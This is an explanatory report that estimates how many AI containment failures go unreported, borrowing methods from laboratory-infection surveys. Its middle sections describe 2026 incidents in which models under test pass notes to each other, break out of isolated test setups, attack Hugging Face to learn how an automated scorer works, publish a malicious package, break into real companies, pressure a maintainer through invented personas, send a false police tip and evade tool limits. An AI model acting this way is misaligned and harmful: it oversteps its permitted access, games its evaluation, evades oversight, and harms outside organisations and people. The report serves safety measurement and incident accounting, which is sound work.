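# Estimating how many AI containment failures go unreported, using laboratory biosafety data

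## How cases disappear from a count of containment failures

A containment failure occurs when something meant to stay inside a controlled setting gets out. In a microbiology laboratory that something is a pathogen, a microbe that causes disease, and in an AI test it is whatever the model can do to other computers. Laboratories and AI developers both keep some record of these failures, but the public sees only part of it. Anyone who wants the real total has to estimate it by starting from the published cases and working back through the points where others dropped out of the count.

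### Laboratories and biosafety levels

In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) define a laboratory-acquired infection as one that a person caught, or can reasonably be supposed to have caught, through exposure to a biological agent during laboratory work. The source can be uncertain, since a technician with salmonella may have caught it from laboratory work or from food. They count accidental pathogen escapes separately. An internal escape gets past the primary barrier, such as a safety cabinet, but stays in the laboratory. An external escape leaves the laboratory, sometimes in an infected employee. Their search of journals, news reports and specialist databases found 309 infections and 16 escapes over about 22 years, which they warn could be only the "tip of the iceberg".

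Biosafety levels 1 to 4 describe the precautions a laboratory takes. At level 1, staff work on open benches with well-understood microbes that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, according to the University of Delaware's *Biosafety Levels*. Level 2 is for microbes of moderate hazard, such as salmonella. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biosafety Level 4 Labs and BSL Information*, level 3 staff handle infectious material inside safety cabinets or in protective clothing, in specially engineered rooms. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, Marburg and Lassa.

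CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the American manual that describes the biosafety levels, is advisory and relies on a risk assessment of each experiment. Failing to follow it does not in itself require anyone to file a report.

### Sandboxes and escapes

AI developers and government institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, often before release. They give a model a task and some tools, and it works through many steps on its own. In a typical test, they hide secret text on another machine in a simulated network and tell the model to break in and fetch it. Each attempt is called a run, and the stored record of what the model wrote and did is called the run's transcript.

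The model acts inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the testing software usually runs outside the sandbox and sends in any code the model asks to execute, so the code runs only inside it. AISI distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limits on the tools the model may use, barriers that stop it from taking over the host computer, and controls on its access to the network, including the internet. A sandbox can have strict isolation of one kind and little or none of another.

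A count needs a broad definition of an evaluation escape, one that covers any containment failure in which a model under test or in training affects systems outside its permitted environment. Developers tend to use the word more narrowly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) defines a sandbox escape as a model exploiting a flaw in the sandbox to reach systems it should not reach, and calls a wrongly set up sandbox a misconfiguration. Both occurred in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that got around the controls isolating them from the internet, while Anthropic's models got out through a connection left open by mistake.

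### Where a case drops out

Manheim, in *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, names three ways a count of laboratory accidents comes out too low: nobody detects the accident, a worker detects it but does not report it, or somebody reports it but the report stays private. For estimation, it helps to split the third into two, making four ways in total, because a report that never leaves the organisation and a report that sits in a regulator's files leave traces in different places.

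Failure to notice is the hardest of these to study. An infected worker may have no symptoms, or may assume they caught the illness outside the lab. Blacksell and colleagues expect this mistake to be most common when the disease is already spreading in the community, as with tuberculosis or COVID-19. In AI testing, the transcripts usually contain the evidence, but somebody has to look at it. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes as they ran, but otherwise relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

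People can notice a case and still not report it. The biosafety officers who answered Manheim's survey named fear of losing a job or funding among the reasons. People can also honestly misjudge a case. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Those warnings were not about escapes, but people would review an alert about an escape in much the same way.

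Other cases disappear because reports of them stop inside the organisation. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed federal departments and agencies with high-containment laboratories and found that some did not routinely report laboratory incidents to their own senior officials. Regulators cannot easily find these incidents, because parts of federal oversight have depended on laboratories monitoring themselves and reporting their own incidents, according to an earlier GAO report.

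Finally, an authority may receive a report and not publish it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, find that the new AI laws allow this. Under the European Union's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, which are not required to publish them. California's law on frontier AI, and New York's from 2027, also do not require public disclosure.

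A fifth loss is temporary. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed intrusions going back to April that the company discovered only in July, by searching old transcripts. Nobody had noticed these escapes in June, but they were public by August. The chance that someone has noticed an event therefore depends on the date of the count, and it can keep rising as long as the transcripts survive and someone keeps searching them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) announced a similar audit of past evaluations.

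### The filters in front of an incident database

Many people will take their published count from a public database of AI incidents, and a database loses cases of its own. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in one:

- detection: the harm occurs and someone could detect it;
- attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of an AI system;
- recording: a record comes into being and survives;
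- disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it;
- capture: the database picks up the report;
- scope: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

A count can also miss a publicly known incident if nobody has yet attributed it to an AI. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, the AI platform Hugging Face reported a security incident the week before OpenAI said that its own models had caused it. A count of AI escapes taken in between would have missed the case, although it was already in the news. The same thing happens in laboratories when people know that a technician has salmonella but don't connect the illness with the technician's lab work.

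A published case can still disappear from the count if a database doesn't capture it or if it falls outside the database's scope. The two large public databases draw mostly on news coverage, which favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English. They are unlikely to include an escape that a developer describes in a technical appendix, with no victim and no headline. Databases can also overcount. One of the two, the OECD's monitor, groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an old event may be entered as a new one. Mengesha and colleagues still think that, for most harms, even a database with some overcounting gives a reasonable lower bound, because so much goes unreported. That seems right for AI harms in general, but there are few published escapes, so it is safer to remove duplicates by hand first.

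### The formula

Let n be the number of published cases and N the true number. Let p₁ be the detection probability, the chance that someone responsible notices an event. Let p₂ be the chance that a noticed event gets reported inside the organisation, p₃ the chance that an internal report goes to an outside authority, and p₄ the chance that a case sent outside is then published. On average

n = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

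and so the estimate of the true number is

N = n ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄).

The multiplier for the published count is 1 divided by the product of the four probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues say that the biases at their filters "compound multiplicatively", but they give no number for any filter. Multiplying the probabilities needs no evidence because each is defined as a share of the cases that passed the previous stage, so all the uncertainty is in the four numbers. The formula also assumes a single route to publication, so cases that a developer publishes directly, without going through an authority, need a separate branch in the calculation.

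Here is an invented example with 100 escapes.

| Stage | Cases left | Share of the line above | Evidence that could measure the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape happens | 100 | | |
| Someone notices | 60 | 0.60 | Fresh searches of old transcripts; seeded tests |
| Reported internally | 45 | 0.75 | Anonymous surveys of staff |
| Sent to an authority | 18 | 0.40 | Audits of internal logs against the authority's files |
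| Published | 9 | 0.50 | The authority's files against the public record |

The product of the shares is 0.09, so about 11 escapes occur for each one published (1 ÷ 0.09). If the analyst counts from a database that captured only six of the nine published cases, the multiplier rises to about 17.

No single source can fill the last column. A staff survey cannot reveal what the staff never saw, as Manheim says of his own. Measuring how much a search misses takes something like a seeded test, in which a known artificial case is planted in the records. An audit of a regulator's files cannot count cases that never reached the regulator. The published count doesn't help either, because nine published cases could come from ten escapes with near-perfect reporting or from a thousand that mostly went unreported.

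It is also easy to count a loss twice. The 0.40 in the table is a share of internal reports. Suppose a study checked a complete list of escapes against an authority's files and found 18% of them there. That figure already accounts for escapes that nobody noticed or reported internally, so multiplying it by 0.60 and 0.75 again would make the share too low and the estimated total too high.

An error in any one share changes the estimate by the same factor. If the detection probability is 0.30 instead of 0.60, the same nine cases imply 200 escapes instead of 100. If all four shares are too high by a factor of 1.5, the estimate is too low by a factor of about five.

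A single multiplier can mislead even when it is correct on average, because serious cases are more likely than minor ones to pass each stage. One officer in Manheim's survey guessed that far fewer than 5% of near misses get reported, compared with perhaps more than 95% of incidents with the most dangerous pathogens. If 10 of the 100 escapes are serious, and 6 of those are published but only 3 of the 90 minor ones are, the overall multiplier is still 11. Multiplying the 6 published serious cases by it gives an estimate of about 67 serious escapes, when there were only 10. Each grade of severity should have its own multiplier where there is enough data.

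The formula fails when the published count is zero, because any multiple of zero is still zero. Given the shares in the table, and if cases drop out independently, there is about a one in twenty chance that none of 32 escapes would appear on the public record. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as absence of harm among the main problems with raw incident counts.

### What depends on the total

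Manheim points out that existing analyses of laboratory accident risk use only reported and publicly available incidents. If the true number of incidents were 11 times the number counted, an accident rate calculated that way would be too low by a factor of 11, and so would any forecast proportional to it.

Day-to-day safety decisions also depend on the count, though less openly. AISI had accepted the risk of giving models open internet access during its cyber tests, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable. An organisation that knows of no past failures has little reason to revisit such a judgement.

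Legislators and regulators mostly want to know whether matters are getting worse. Yearly counts can show this even if the multiplier for unreported cases is unknown, as long as it stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this in preferring trends to absolute numbers. The assumption is doubtful for escapes in 2026, when developers had just begun to search their old transcripts. A new law can also change the multiplier. If the authority in the table had to publish every case it received, the same 100 escapes would produce 18 published cases instead of nine, and the public record would show escapes doubling when only the rule had changed.

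## Deciding what counts as an escape

The formula starts from n, the number of published cases. Counting them requires a case definition, which determines whether an event counts, and a unit, which determines whether four attacks on the same company are one case or four. Turning the count into a rate also requires a denominator. The 2026 disclosures are few enough to examine one at a time, but they contain anywhere from one case to more than 700, depending on the definition and unit.

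### What happened in the disclosed cases

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. The agents, each a separate run of a model, were supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that tens of thousands of agents were launched. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They got into Hugging Face's production systems and copied credentials and some private data. OpenAI found that, on the way, they also used a customer's account at a second company and took over someone's application on Modal, a cloud service. An internal research model did most of this, and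 GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one test, the made-up target company shared its name with a real website, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Anthropic reported that the package ran on 15 real systems and that the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In September, Anthropic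 added the fourth incident, which took place in January, when an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

OpenAI had a very similar case with the same partner. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Irregular found that OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the test.

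AISI left the internet connection open so that agents could download the tools they needed. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and found that an agent took action against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing several people and using them to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

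Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases that the company considers much less severe than its four earlier incidents. The cases fall into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits in the model's own web tool. In October 2026, Fortune reported one of these cases, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website.

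### Three possible rules

A narrow rule would count an event only if the model broke a barrier. Anthropic defines a sandbox escape in nearly the same way, and AISI seems to have had a similar rule in mind when it wrote that its case was "not a case of a model escaping". The rule would include the Hugging Face attack but exclude Anthropic's four incidents, AISI's case and OpenAI's case with Irregular, because in each of those the way out was already open.

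That rule is sensible for testing how strong a sandbox is, but poor for estimating how often models do things to outsiders, because whether the same behaviour counts depends on how someone set up the network. The fact that Opus 4.7 found the connection open did not make things any better for the company it broke into.

Under a middle rule, an event counts if the model affected outsiders' systems without permission. All the cases in the last paragraph but one then count. A wide rule adds near misses, such as a failed attempt to reach the internet.

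The count can fall from one rule to the next, because a model can break a barrier and affect only its own developer, so a rule doesn't always include everything the previous one did. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack also describes what the company's agents did in the two months before the attack. The following list breaks the report's account into individual events.

| Event in OpenAI's report | Broke a barrier? | Affected outsiders' systems without permission? |
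|---|---|---|
| 8 May: an agent in training tries to reach the internet and fails | No | No |
| 12–13 May: agents that should be isolated leave notes for each other on an internal server | No | No |
| 13 May: an agent with permitted web access uses a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file | No | Yes |
| 26 May: agents get onto the internet through a flaw in the internal server | Yes | No |
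| 26 May: agents in other work use exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face | No | Yes |
| 26 June – 4 July: agents take administrator control of the internal server, which later fails | Yes | No |
| 8–19 July: the attack on Hugging Face, and attacks on OpenAI's own research systems | Yes | Yes |

The narrow and middle rules each give three cases, but only the July attack is on both lists. The wide rule gives seven. Some of the answers are debatable. OpenAI says the attacks on its own systems played no part in the compromise of Hugging Face, so the last row could be two events. OpenAI also has no evidence linking the repository created on 26 May to the July attack. Most people will still remember all of this as one incident because it was made public under one name.

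### Permission and belief

The middle rule depends on whose permission is meant. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents told the model which systems were in scope, and AISI had not told its agents to keep away from real people. If permission means the instructions given to the model, a lawyerly reader could argue that nobody had forbidden anything. It is better to ask whether the owner of the affected system had agreed, because that question has a clear answer in nearly every case and an outside investigator can settle it without seeing the prompt.

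The owner's permission also excludes ordinary web use from the count. Downloading a public file has some effect on someone's server, but the owner put the file there for anyone to take. Getting around a fee does count, because the owner had set a condition. Of Anthropic's October categories, then, the commands run on a server and the access to restricted data count. The link-shortening doesn't, because it evaded a limit in Anthropic's own tool. The police tip is harder to classify. Anyone can use a tip line, but the police presumably invite only tips that the sender believes, so it probably counts, at the lowest level of severity.

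Anthropic's change of mind over the summer is a good reason to define an escape without regard to whether the model believed its target was simulated. In July Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend), because the models had been told they had no internet access and repeatedly described what they found as part of the exercise. By September Anthropic thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what a model wrote about its own beliefs. A count that excluded sincere mistakes would have had to change between the two reports, even though the events were the same.

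Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI reached a similar view from experiments, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They put the model into simulated copies of the original test and found that it often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A simpler argument for counting these cases is that the system's owner has had an intruder, whatever the intruder believed.

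### Exposure, infection and release

Laboratories distinguish between releases, infections and exposures, but AI developers mostly lack equivalent terms. Suppose a faulty safety cabinet lets a pathogen into a room where 20 people are working, and four of them fall ill. This can correctly be counted as one release, four infections or 20 exposures. The Opus 4.7 incident has the same structure. It involved one faulty test, four runs in which the model attacked the real company, and some number of other runs in which the connection was open but the model didn't use it.

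Blacksell and colleagues distinguish between internal and external escapes of pathogens, and the distinction also applies to AI. OpenAI's agents made an internal escape when they took control of a company server in June.

The laboratory comparison does not fit AISI's case. No laboratory deliberately gives a microbe a way out and relies on it to stay inside, but all 122 of AISI's runs were exposed, in the laboratory sense, by design. Definitions of a pathogen release tend to be based on barriers, and a definition of that kind would miss AISI's case. This is another reason to prefer the middle rule for AI.

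Confusion starts when a report uses one of these words without saying what it covers. A reader looking for the number of laboratory "accidents" in the review by Blacksell and colleagues could settle on 309 (the infections), 16 (the escapes) or 325 (the total). The AI disclosures have the same problem on a smaller scale. AISI writes of 19 "cases" in its test and adds that they were not separate incidents. Axios, reporting the same day, calls them 19 actions and says they are not 19 different cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the actions "impacted real people and organizations", while AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Both statements can be true, since being bothered by an invented person is an impact and may not be a harm, but a database that records whether harm occurred will give different answers depending on which account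 its staff read.

A vague definition also makes the multiplier unreliable. In Manheim's survey, one biosafety officer guessed at reporting rates that imply a multiplier of more than 20 for near misses and about 1 for incidents with the most dangerous pathogens. An analyst who applied the near-miss multiplier to a list of serious incidents would get an estimate about 20 times too high. The count and the multiplier must use the same definition, so analysts using laboratory data often have to check what survey respondents thought the question covered.

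### One incident or 700 agents

Even with the middle rule settled, the total depends on the unit.

| Disclosure | Incidents | Runs in which a model acted on outsiders | Other counts in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face and the two earlier events in May | 3 | About 700 in the July attack | About 1,200 agents on the message board |
| Anthropic, in Irregular's tests | 4 | 7 | At least 15 outside systems ran the package |
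| OpenAI, in Irregular's test | 1 | At least 1 | |
| AISI | 1 | 10 | 19 actions |
| Total | 9 | At least 718 | |

The table excludes Anthropic's October cases because a category can hold any number of events and because some of the cases come from staff using the model rather than from tests.

The figures in AISI's case are easy to mix up because the same events can be counted as one report, one security incident, ten runs or 19 actions. The ten runs were nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 came from a single line of activity by one agent, so the action count largely depends on how much that agent did and how finely AISI's reviewers divided up its activity.

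Counting runs has a different drawback, which is that about 98% of the runs in the table belong to the Hugging Face attack, so the total mostly measures one event. Multiplying by 11, as in the invented example earlier, turns nine incidents into about 100, which is at least imaginable, but it turns 718 runs into about 8,000. Nearly all of those would be extra participants in attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and there is no evidence for them.

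The figure of 700 is uncertain. METR had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, but it warns that a small fraction of the activity was missing from both. It also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Nobody doubts, however, that there was one attack. Different investigators are generally most likely to agree when they count incidents, although the table of OpenAI's events shows that they won't always.

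Escapes could also be counted by their victims. This suits a regulator, and victims may keep their own records, which could be used to check the developers' lists. But Mythos 5 had no information about the security company when it published its package, and the number of systems that happened to install the package in about an hour has little to do with how often models escape.

### Denominators

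To compare escape counts between organisations, or to estimate the count at one that hasn't looked for escapes, we first need to divide by the amount of testing. The number of runs is the obvious measure of testing, but using it gives strange results.

AISI had ten bad runs in 122, or about 8%. Anthropic's first search found six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two rates cover different kinds of runs. Every AISI run had an open connection and the same difficult challenge. Anthropic's total includes every run it reviewed in which Claude could have obtained internet access, across many tests. A fairer comparison would divide Anthropic's six by only the runs in which the connection was open and the model was attempting a comparable task, which could be far fewer than 141,006.

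The overall rate also depends on how often each model is run. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 21% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. The overall rate was 8%, but it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more times.

Cases in the numerator also have to come from the runs in the denominator. Anthropic's fourth incident turned up in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, so dividing seven runs by 141,006 is a mistake. Anthropic later widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The rate has fallen by a factor of nearly 3,000 without any change in what the models did. The larger set includes training environments, tests unrelated to hacking, and logs of subagents (helpers that a model starts during a run), so a transcript in it is often not a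 run.

Agent-hours would be fairer in one respect, because a run that lasts all day has more opportunities to go wrong than one that ends in ten minutes. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. OpenAI found that agents using unusually large amounts of reasoning effort drove the Hugging Face attack, and that some agents turned to riskier strategies as they used more. But it is hard to get the hours for all the runs in which nothing happened. METR could say only that the transcripts it read were extremely long, because OpenAI had some of the quantitative detail removed.

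A third option is to count evaluation environments (distinct test set-ups) and calculate the share that had an unintended way out. This comes closest to measuring what caused most of the cases. It is similar to a laboratory inspector counting faulty cabinets, and an organisation could do it by checking its own list of tests. It would not capture AISI's case, in which the way out was intended.

The number of organisations is the weakest choice of denominator. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all looked for escapes and all found some, which gives a rate of 100%. An organisation that searched and found nothing has much less reason to publish, so the true rate among those that searched could be much lower. Counting organisations is still useful for showing that the evidence rests on very few independent searches.

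### Why one misconfiguration makes many runs count as few

Standard methods for putting a margin of error on a rate assume that the runs are independent, but in these cases they were far from independent. All of Anthropic's incidents came from one partner's tests and the same kind of misconfiguration. The four Opus 4.7 runs had the same fictional company and therefore the same real victim. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The 700 agents at Hugging Face were working together.

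In an invented example, a developer runs each of ten test environments 100 times. One environment has an open connection, and the model attacks someone in 7 of its 100 runs. It attacks no one in the other nine environments. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent gives a rate of 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 1.4%, which looks fairly precise.

But the developer has learned only that one environment in ten was faulty, which is compatible with a true share of 0.3% to 45%. Even if we knew that a faulty environment leads to attacks in 7% of runs, the rate per run could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 3%. This interval is more than twice as wide as the earlier one and spans two orders of magnitude.

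Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs in each environment, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same environment, from 0 if their outcomes are unrelated to 1 if their outcomes are always the same. In the example, m is 100 and ρ is about 0.06, so the design effect is about 7 and the 1,000 runs carry roughly as much information as 140 independent ones. With a single faulty environment, even this estimate is optimistic, because ρ is then little more than a guess.

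Clustering also affects what gets published. The earlier figure of one in twenty, for the chance that none of 32 escapes reaches the public record, is right only if each escape is published independently of the others. Suppose instead that the 32 escapes are runs from four incidents, that each incident has the same 9% chance of publication, and that the runs in an incident are published together or not at all, as they probably would be once somebody had found the fault. The chance that none is published rises to 0.91⁴, or about 69%. So if a developer runs many tests in a few environments and reports no escapes, that is weak evidence that none occurred.

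### A definition for the calculations

The estimates that follow count external evaluation escapes, in which a model under test or in training affects a system, account or data belonging to someone other than the organisations running the test, without the owner's permission. An event counts whether or not the model had to break a barrier, whatever its prompt allowed, and whether or not it believed the target was real. Internal escapes, near misses and events in everyday use of a model by a developer's staff are also worth recording, but in separate tallies with their own multipliers.

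An incident includes every run of the same exercise that escaped, plus any other runs that used information those runs left behind. By this rule, the disclosures from July to early September 2026 contain nine incidents. In six, a model broke into an outside party's systems: Anthropic's four, the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's case with Irregular. The other three, AISI's case and the two events in May, had minor effects as far as anyone knows. AISI's case counts as minor because the grading is based on what happened, and its agent's most serious attempts failed.

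Analysts should also record which testing set-up each incident came from, because the margin of error depends on it. The nine incidents came from only three set-ups: three from OpenAI's research infrastructure, five from Irregular's test environments, and one from AISI's own tests. The best denominator for a rate is the number of runs that had a working connection to the outside, grouped by environment. AISI had 122 such runs. For the other two set-ups, analysts have to assume a number and show how much the result changes when they vary it.

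## What laboratory records show about uncounted infections

The nine published incidents give the n in the formula, but AI developers' history is too short to provide the multiplier. Microbiologists have been collecting cases of laboratory-acquired infection for more than a century. In a few cases, someone counted the same infections in two ways, for instance by asking laboratories directly and then checking how many had appeared in journals. The ratio of the two counts is a multiplier for one part of the route from infection to publication. Few of these researchers set out to measure under-reporting, so most of the ratios have to be calculated from their counts.

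### Sulkin and Pike's questionnaire

In 1949 the American microbiologists Sulkin and Pike published a collection of 222 viral infections caught in laboratories, 21 of them fatal. In 1950 they sent a questionnaire to about 5,000 American laboratories, asking about infections that had gone unreported, and slightly more than half replied. Their 1951 study lists 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Only a third of the infections had already appeared in the scientific literature. Phillips and Bailey, in *Hazards of Mouth Pipetting*, date the cases to between 1930 and 1950, so some respondents were describing infections from 20 years earlier.

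Summaries of the survey usually add that about 16% of the infections followed a known accident. *Biological Safety in the Animal Laboratory* (Phillips and Jemski, 1963) gives a range of 16–20% for the same survey. It reproduces a breakdown of 1,087 of the cases, in which 213 infections followed known accidents. Both ends of the range almost certainly come from these 213 infections, which are 20% of the 1,087 cases and 16% of all 1,342. For most of the other cases in the breakdown, Sulkin and Pike could say only what kind of work the person had been doing.

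Better investigation finds the cause of only a few more infections. At Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research centre, ordinary reports in the 1950s gave a cause for 30% of infections, and exhaustive investigation by safety staff raised this only to 35%. The staff found the cause of every mechanical or chemical injury that kept someone off work. An analyst who counted infections from a log of known accidents would therefore find about one in five or six at the rates in Sulkin and Pike's survey, and about one in three at Fort Detrick's higher rate.

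Phillips and Jemski also report a survey that Phillips finished in 1960, covering 102 laboratories in 18 countries over roughly ten years. It counted 426 infections, 17 of them fatal. But 73 of the laboratories kept no written records of infections, and 92 kept none of accidents. Twelve laboratories said they had had infections but did not list them. If those twelve averaged as many infections as the 65 that listed theirs, the total would rise to about 505, which gives a multiplier of 1.2 for the unlisted infections alone.

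Pike kept adding to the collection. By 1976 it held 3,921 infections with 159 different agents, including 2,465 infections in the United States, according to Willemarck, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues (2015), in *Laboratory-Acquired Infections in Belgium (2007-2012)*. The 1976 total is a running sum over about 45 years. It mixes published cases with cases from questionnaires, and about a third of it is the 1951 survey. It therefore doesn't measure how common these infections are, though people often cite it as if it did, and it isn't enough on its own to calculate a ratio.

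### A multiplier of three

The 1951 survey gives the simplest multiplier in the laboratory literature. If a third of known infections are published, then

estimated infections = published infections × 3.

About 447 of the 1,342 known infections were published, or one in three. Three infections for every published one is a minimum estimate, because the count of 1,342 left out many infections.

Nearly half of the laboratories did not reply. If they had as many unpublished infections as the laboratories that replied, the unpublished total would be about 1,790 instead of 895. The multiplier would then be about five, assuming Sulkin and Pike had already found the published infections from both groups. The laboratories that did not reply may have had fewer infections to report, or they may have had more and not wanted to disclose them.

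The people who replied could also report only infections they knew about. The one-third publication rate therefore estimates p₃ × p₄, the share of internally known cases that reach the public. It leaves out p₁ and p₂, the chances that someone notices an infection and then reports it inside the laboratory. Including them at 0.60 and 0.75, the invented values from the earlier example, raises the multiplier from three to 6.7. The multiplier would stay at three only if someone had noticed every infection and the person who replied had heard of each one and remembered it for up to 20 years.

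The figure of one third for the share of infections that are published is also old. Laboratory infections were more newsworthy in 1940 than they are now, and journals today have little reason to publish another ordinary case of salmonella. Evidence from Belgium suggests that the published share there has been far below a third this century.

### Infections per worker

Other researchers have measured rates instead of totals. Jacobson and colleagues asked supervisors about infections among 1,191 clinical laboratory workers in Utah between 1978 and 1982. The annual rate was 3 infections per 1,000 workers. It was 5.0 in laboratories with fewer than 25 employees and 1.5 in larger ones. Later surveys of clinical and public health laboratories in the United States and Japan gave rates between 1.4 and 3.5.

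Multiplying an infection rate by the number of workers gives an expected total to compare with known cases. By one estimate, about 250,000 people worked in American public health and clinical laboratories in 1977. At Utah's rate, they would have had about 750 infections a year, or between 375 and 1,250 at the rates for large and small laboratories. Pike's collection has about 54 American infections a year, so the expected total is about 14 times the recorded one, with a range from 7 to 23. This ratio is rough. It is too high because the workforce was smaller for most of the period Pike covered, but too low as a multiplier for published clinical cases because his collection includes research laboratories and unpublished cases.

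The Utah rates are based on few infections. A rate of 3 per 1,000 among 1,191 people over five years comes to about 18. The difference between small and large laboratories could be partly chance. Small laboratories may also have been more dangerous, or a supervisor with ten staff may have known more about their illnesses than a supervisor with a hundred. If better knowledge explained the whole difference, supervisors in large laboratories were missing at least 70% of infections. The survey can't separate these two explanations, and anyone who compares escape rates at a small AI developer and a large one will have the same problem.

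Reported rates are much lower for laboratories with the strictest precautions. In *Survey of laboratory-acquired infections around the world*, Wurtz, Papa and colleagues (2016) surveyed level 3 and 4 laboratories in several countries and concluded that infections there had become "infrequent and even rare". Official American data also show a low rate. Laboratories in the United States must report infections with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government regards as severe threats to health. Between 2004 and 2010, about 10,000 researchers had access to these agents, and the official count was eight infections, or roughly 0.1 per 1,000 people a year.

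That is about one twenty-sixth of the Utah rate. Some of the difference must be real, because the precautions are stricter and the two groups worked decades apart with different microbes. But a laboratory with an embarrassing record has less reason to volunteer for a survey, and Wurtz and colleagues write that nobody can determine the real number of people infected. Their survey can't be used to calculate a multiplier without a second count of the same infections, but the gap in rates is a reason not to apply a multiplier from ordinary clinical laboratories to level 4 laboratories.

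### Belgium, 2007–2012

The Belgian survey is the most useful source for estimation because Willemarck and colleagues asked several groups about the same period and then checked their answers against official files.

The first questionnaire went to biosafety officers, prevention officers (who handle general workplace safety) and occupational health practitioners at 206 companies and public institutions, and 119 institutions completed it. The second was for staff who handled microbes at 26 institutions chosen because they worked with pathogens that often cause laboratory infections. Of the 873 employees invited, 417 answered. Both questionnaires were anonymous.

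Seventy-six of the staff reported 140 infections. Willemarck and colleagues removed apparent duplicates and cases that did not seem to come from laboratory work, and counted 75 to 94 distinct infections across the two questionnaires. They give a range because they could not always tell whether an officer and an employee were describing the same case.

| Who knew of the infection | Infections, 2007–2012 |
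|---|---|
| Either group | 75–94 |
| Laboratory staff | 68 |
| Officers and health practitioners | 26 |
| Fund for Occupational Diseases | 2 |
| Labour ministry, under the 1999 decree | 0 |

All but one of the 26 institutions in the staff survey also took part in the officers' survey. The staff named 2.6 times as many infections as the officers did, even though the officers' answers covered more than four times as many institutions. The ratio is probably higher for the institutions that both groups covered. In Belgium, safety offices would have given a poor count of infections, although they are the obvious place to ask for one. No two of the three professions among the officers named the same infection, even though people from the same institution were answering the same questions.

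The staff were also asked what happens after a spill, a needle injury or another incident. Employees reported about 65% of incidents without prompting. When they did not report one, the most common reason was that they thought it too minor (66% of cases). Fear or shame played a part in 29%. Employees may have misjudged which incidents were minor, since only 13% of the staff, when asked to describe the riskiest thing they did, gave an adequate answer that covered the microbe, the activity and the route of infection.

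Even fewer cases reached the Fund for Occupational Diseases, which recognises work-related illness. It had only four laboratory infections on file for the period, two of tuberculosis and two of Epstein-Barr virus. Of these, the survey had found only the tuberculosis infections, so the Fund had 2 of the 75 to 94 infections, a multiplier of 38 to 47.

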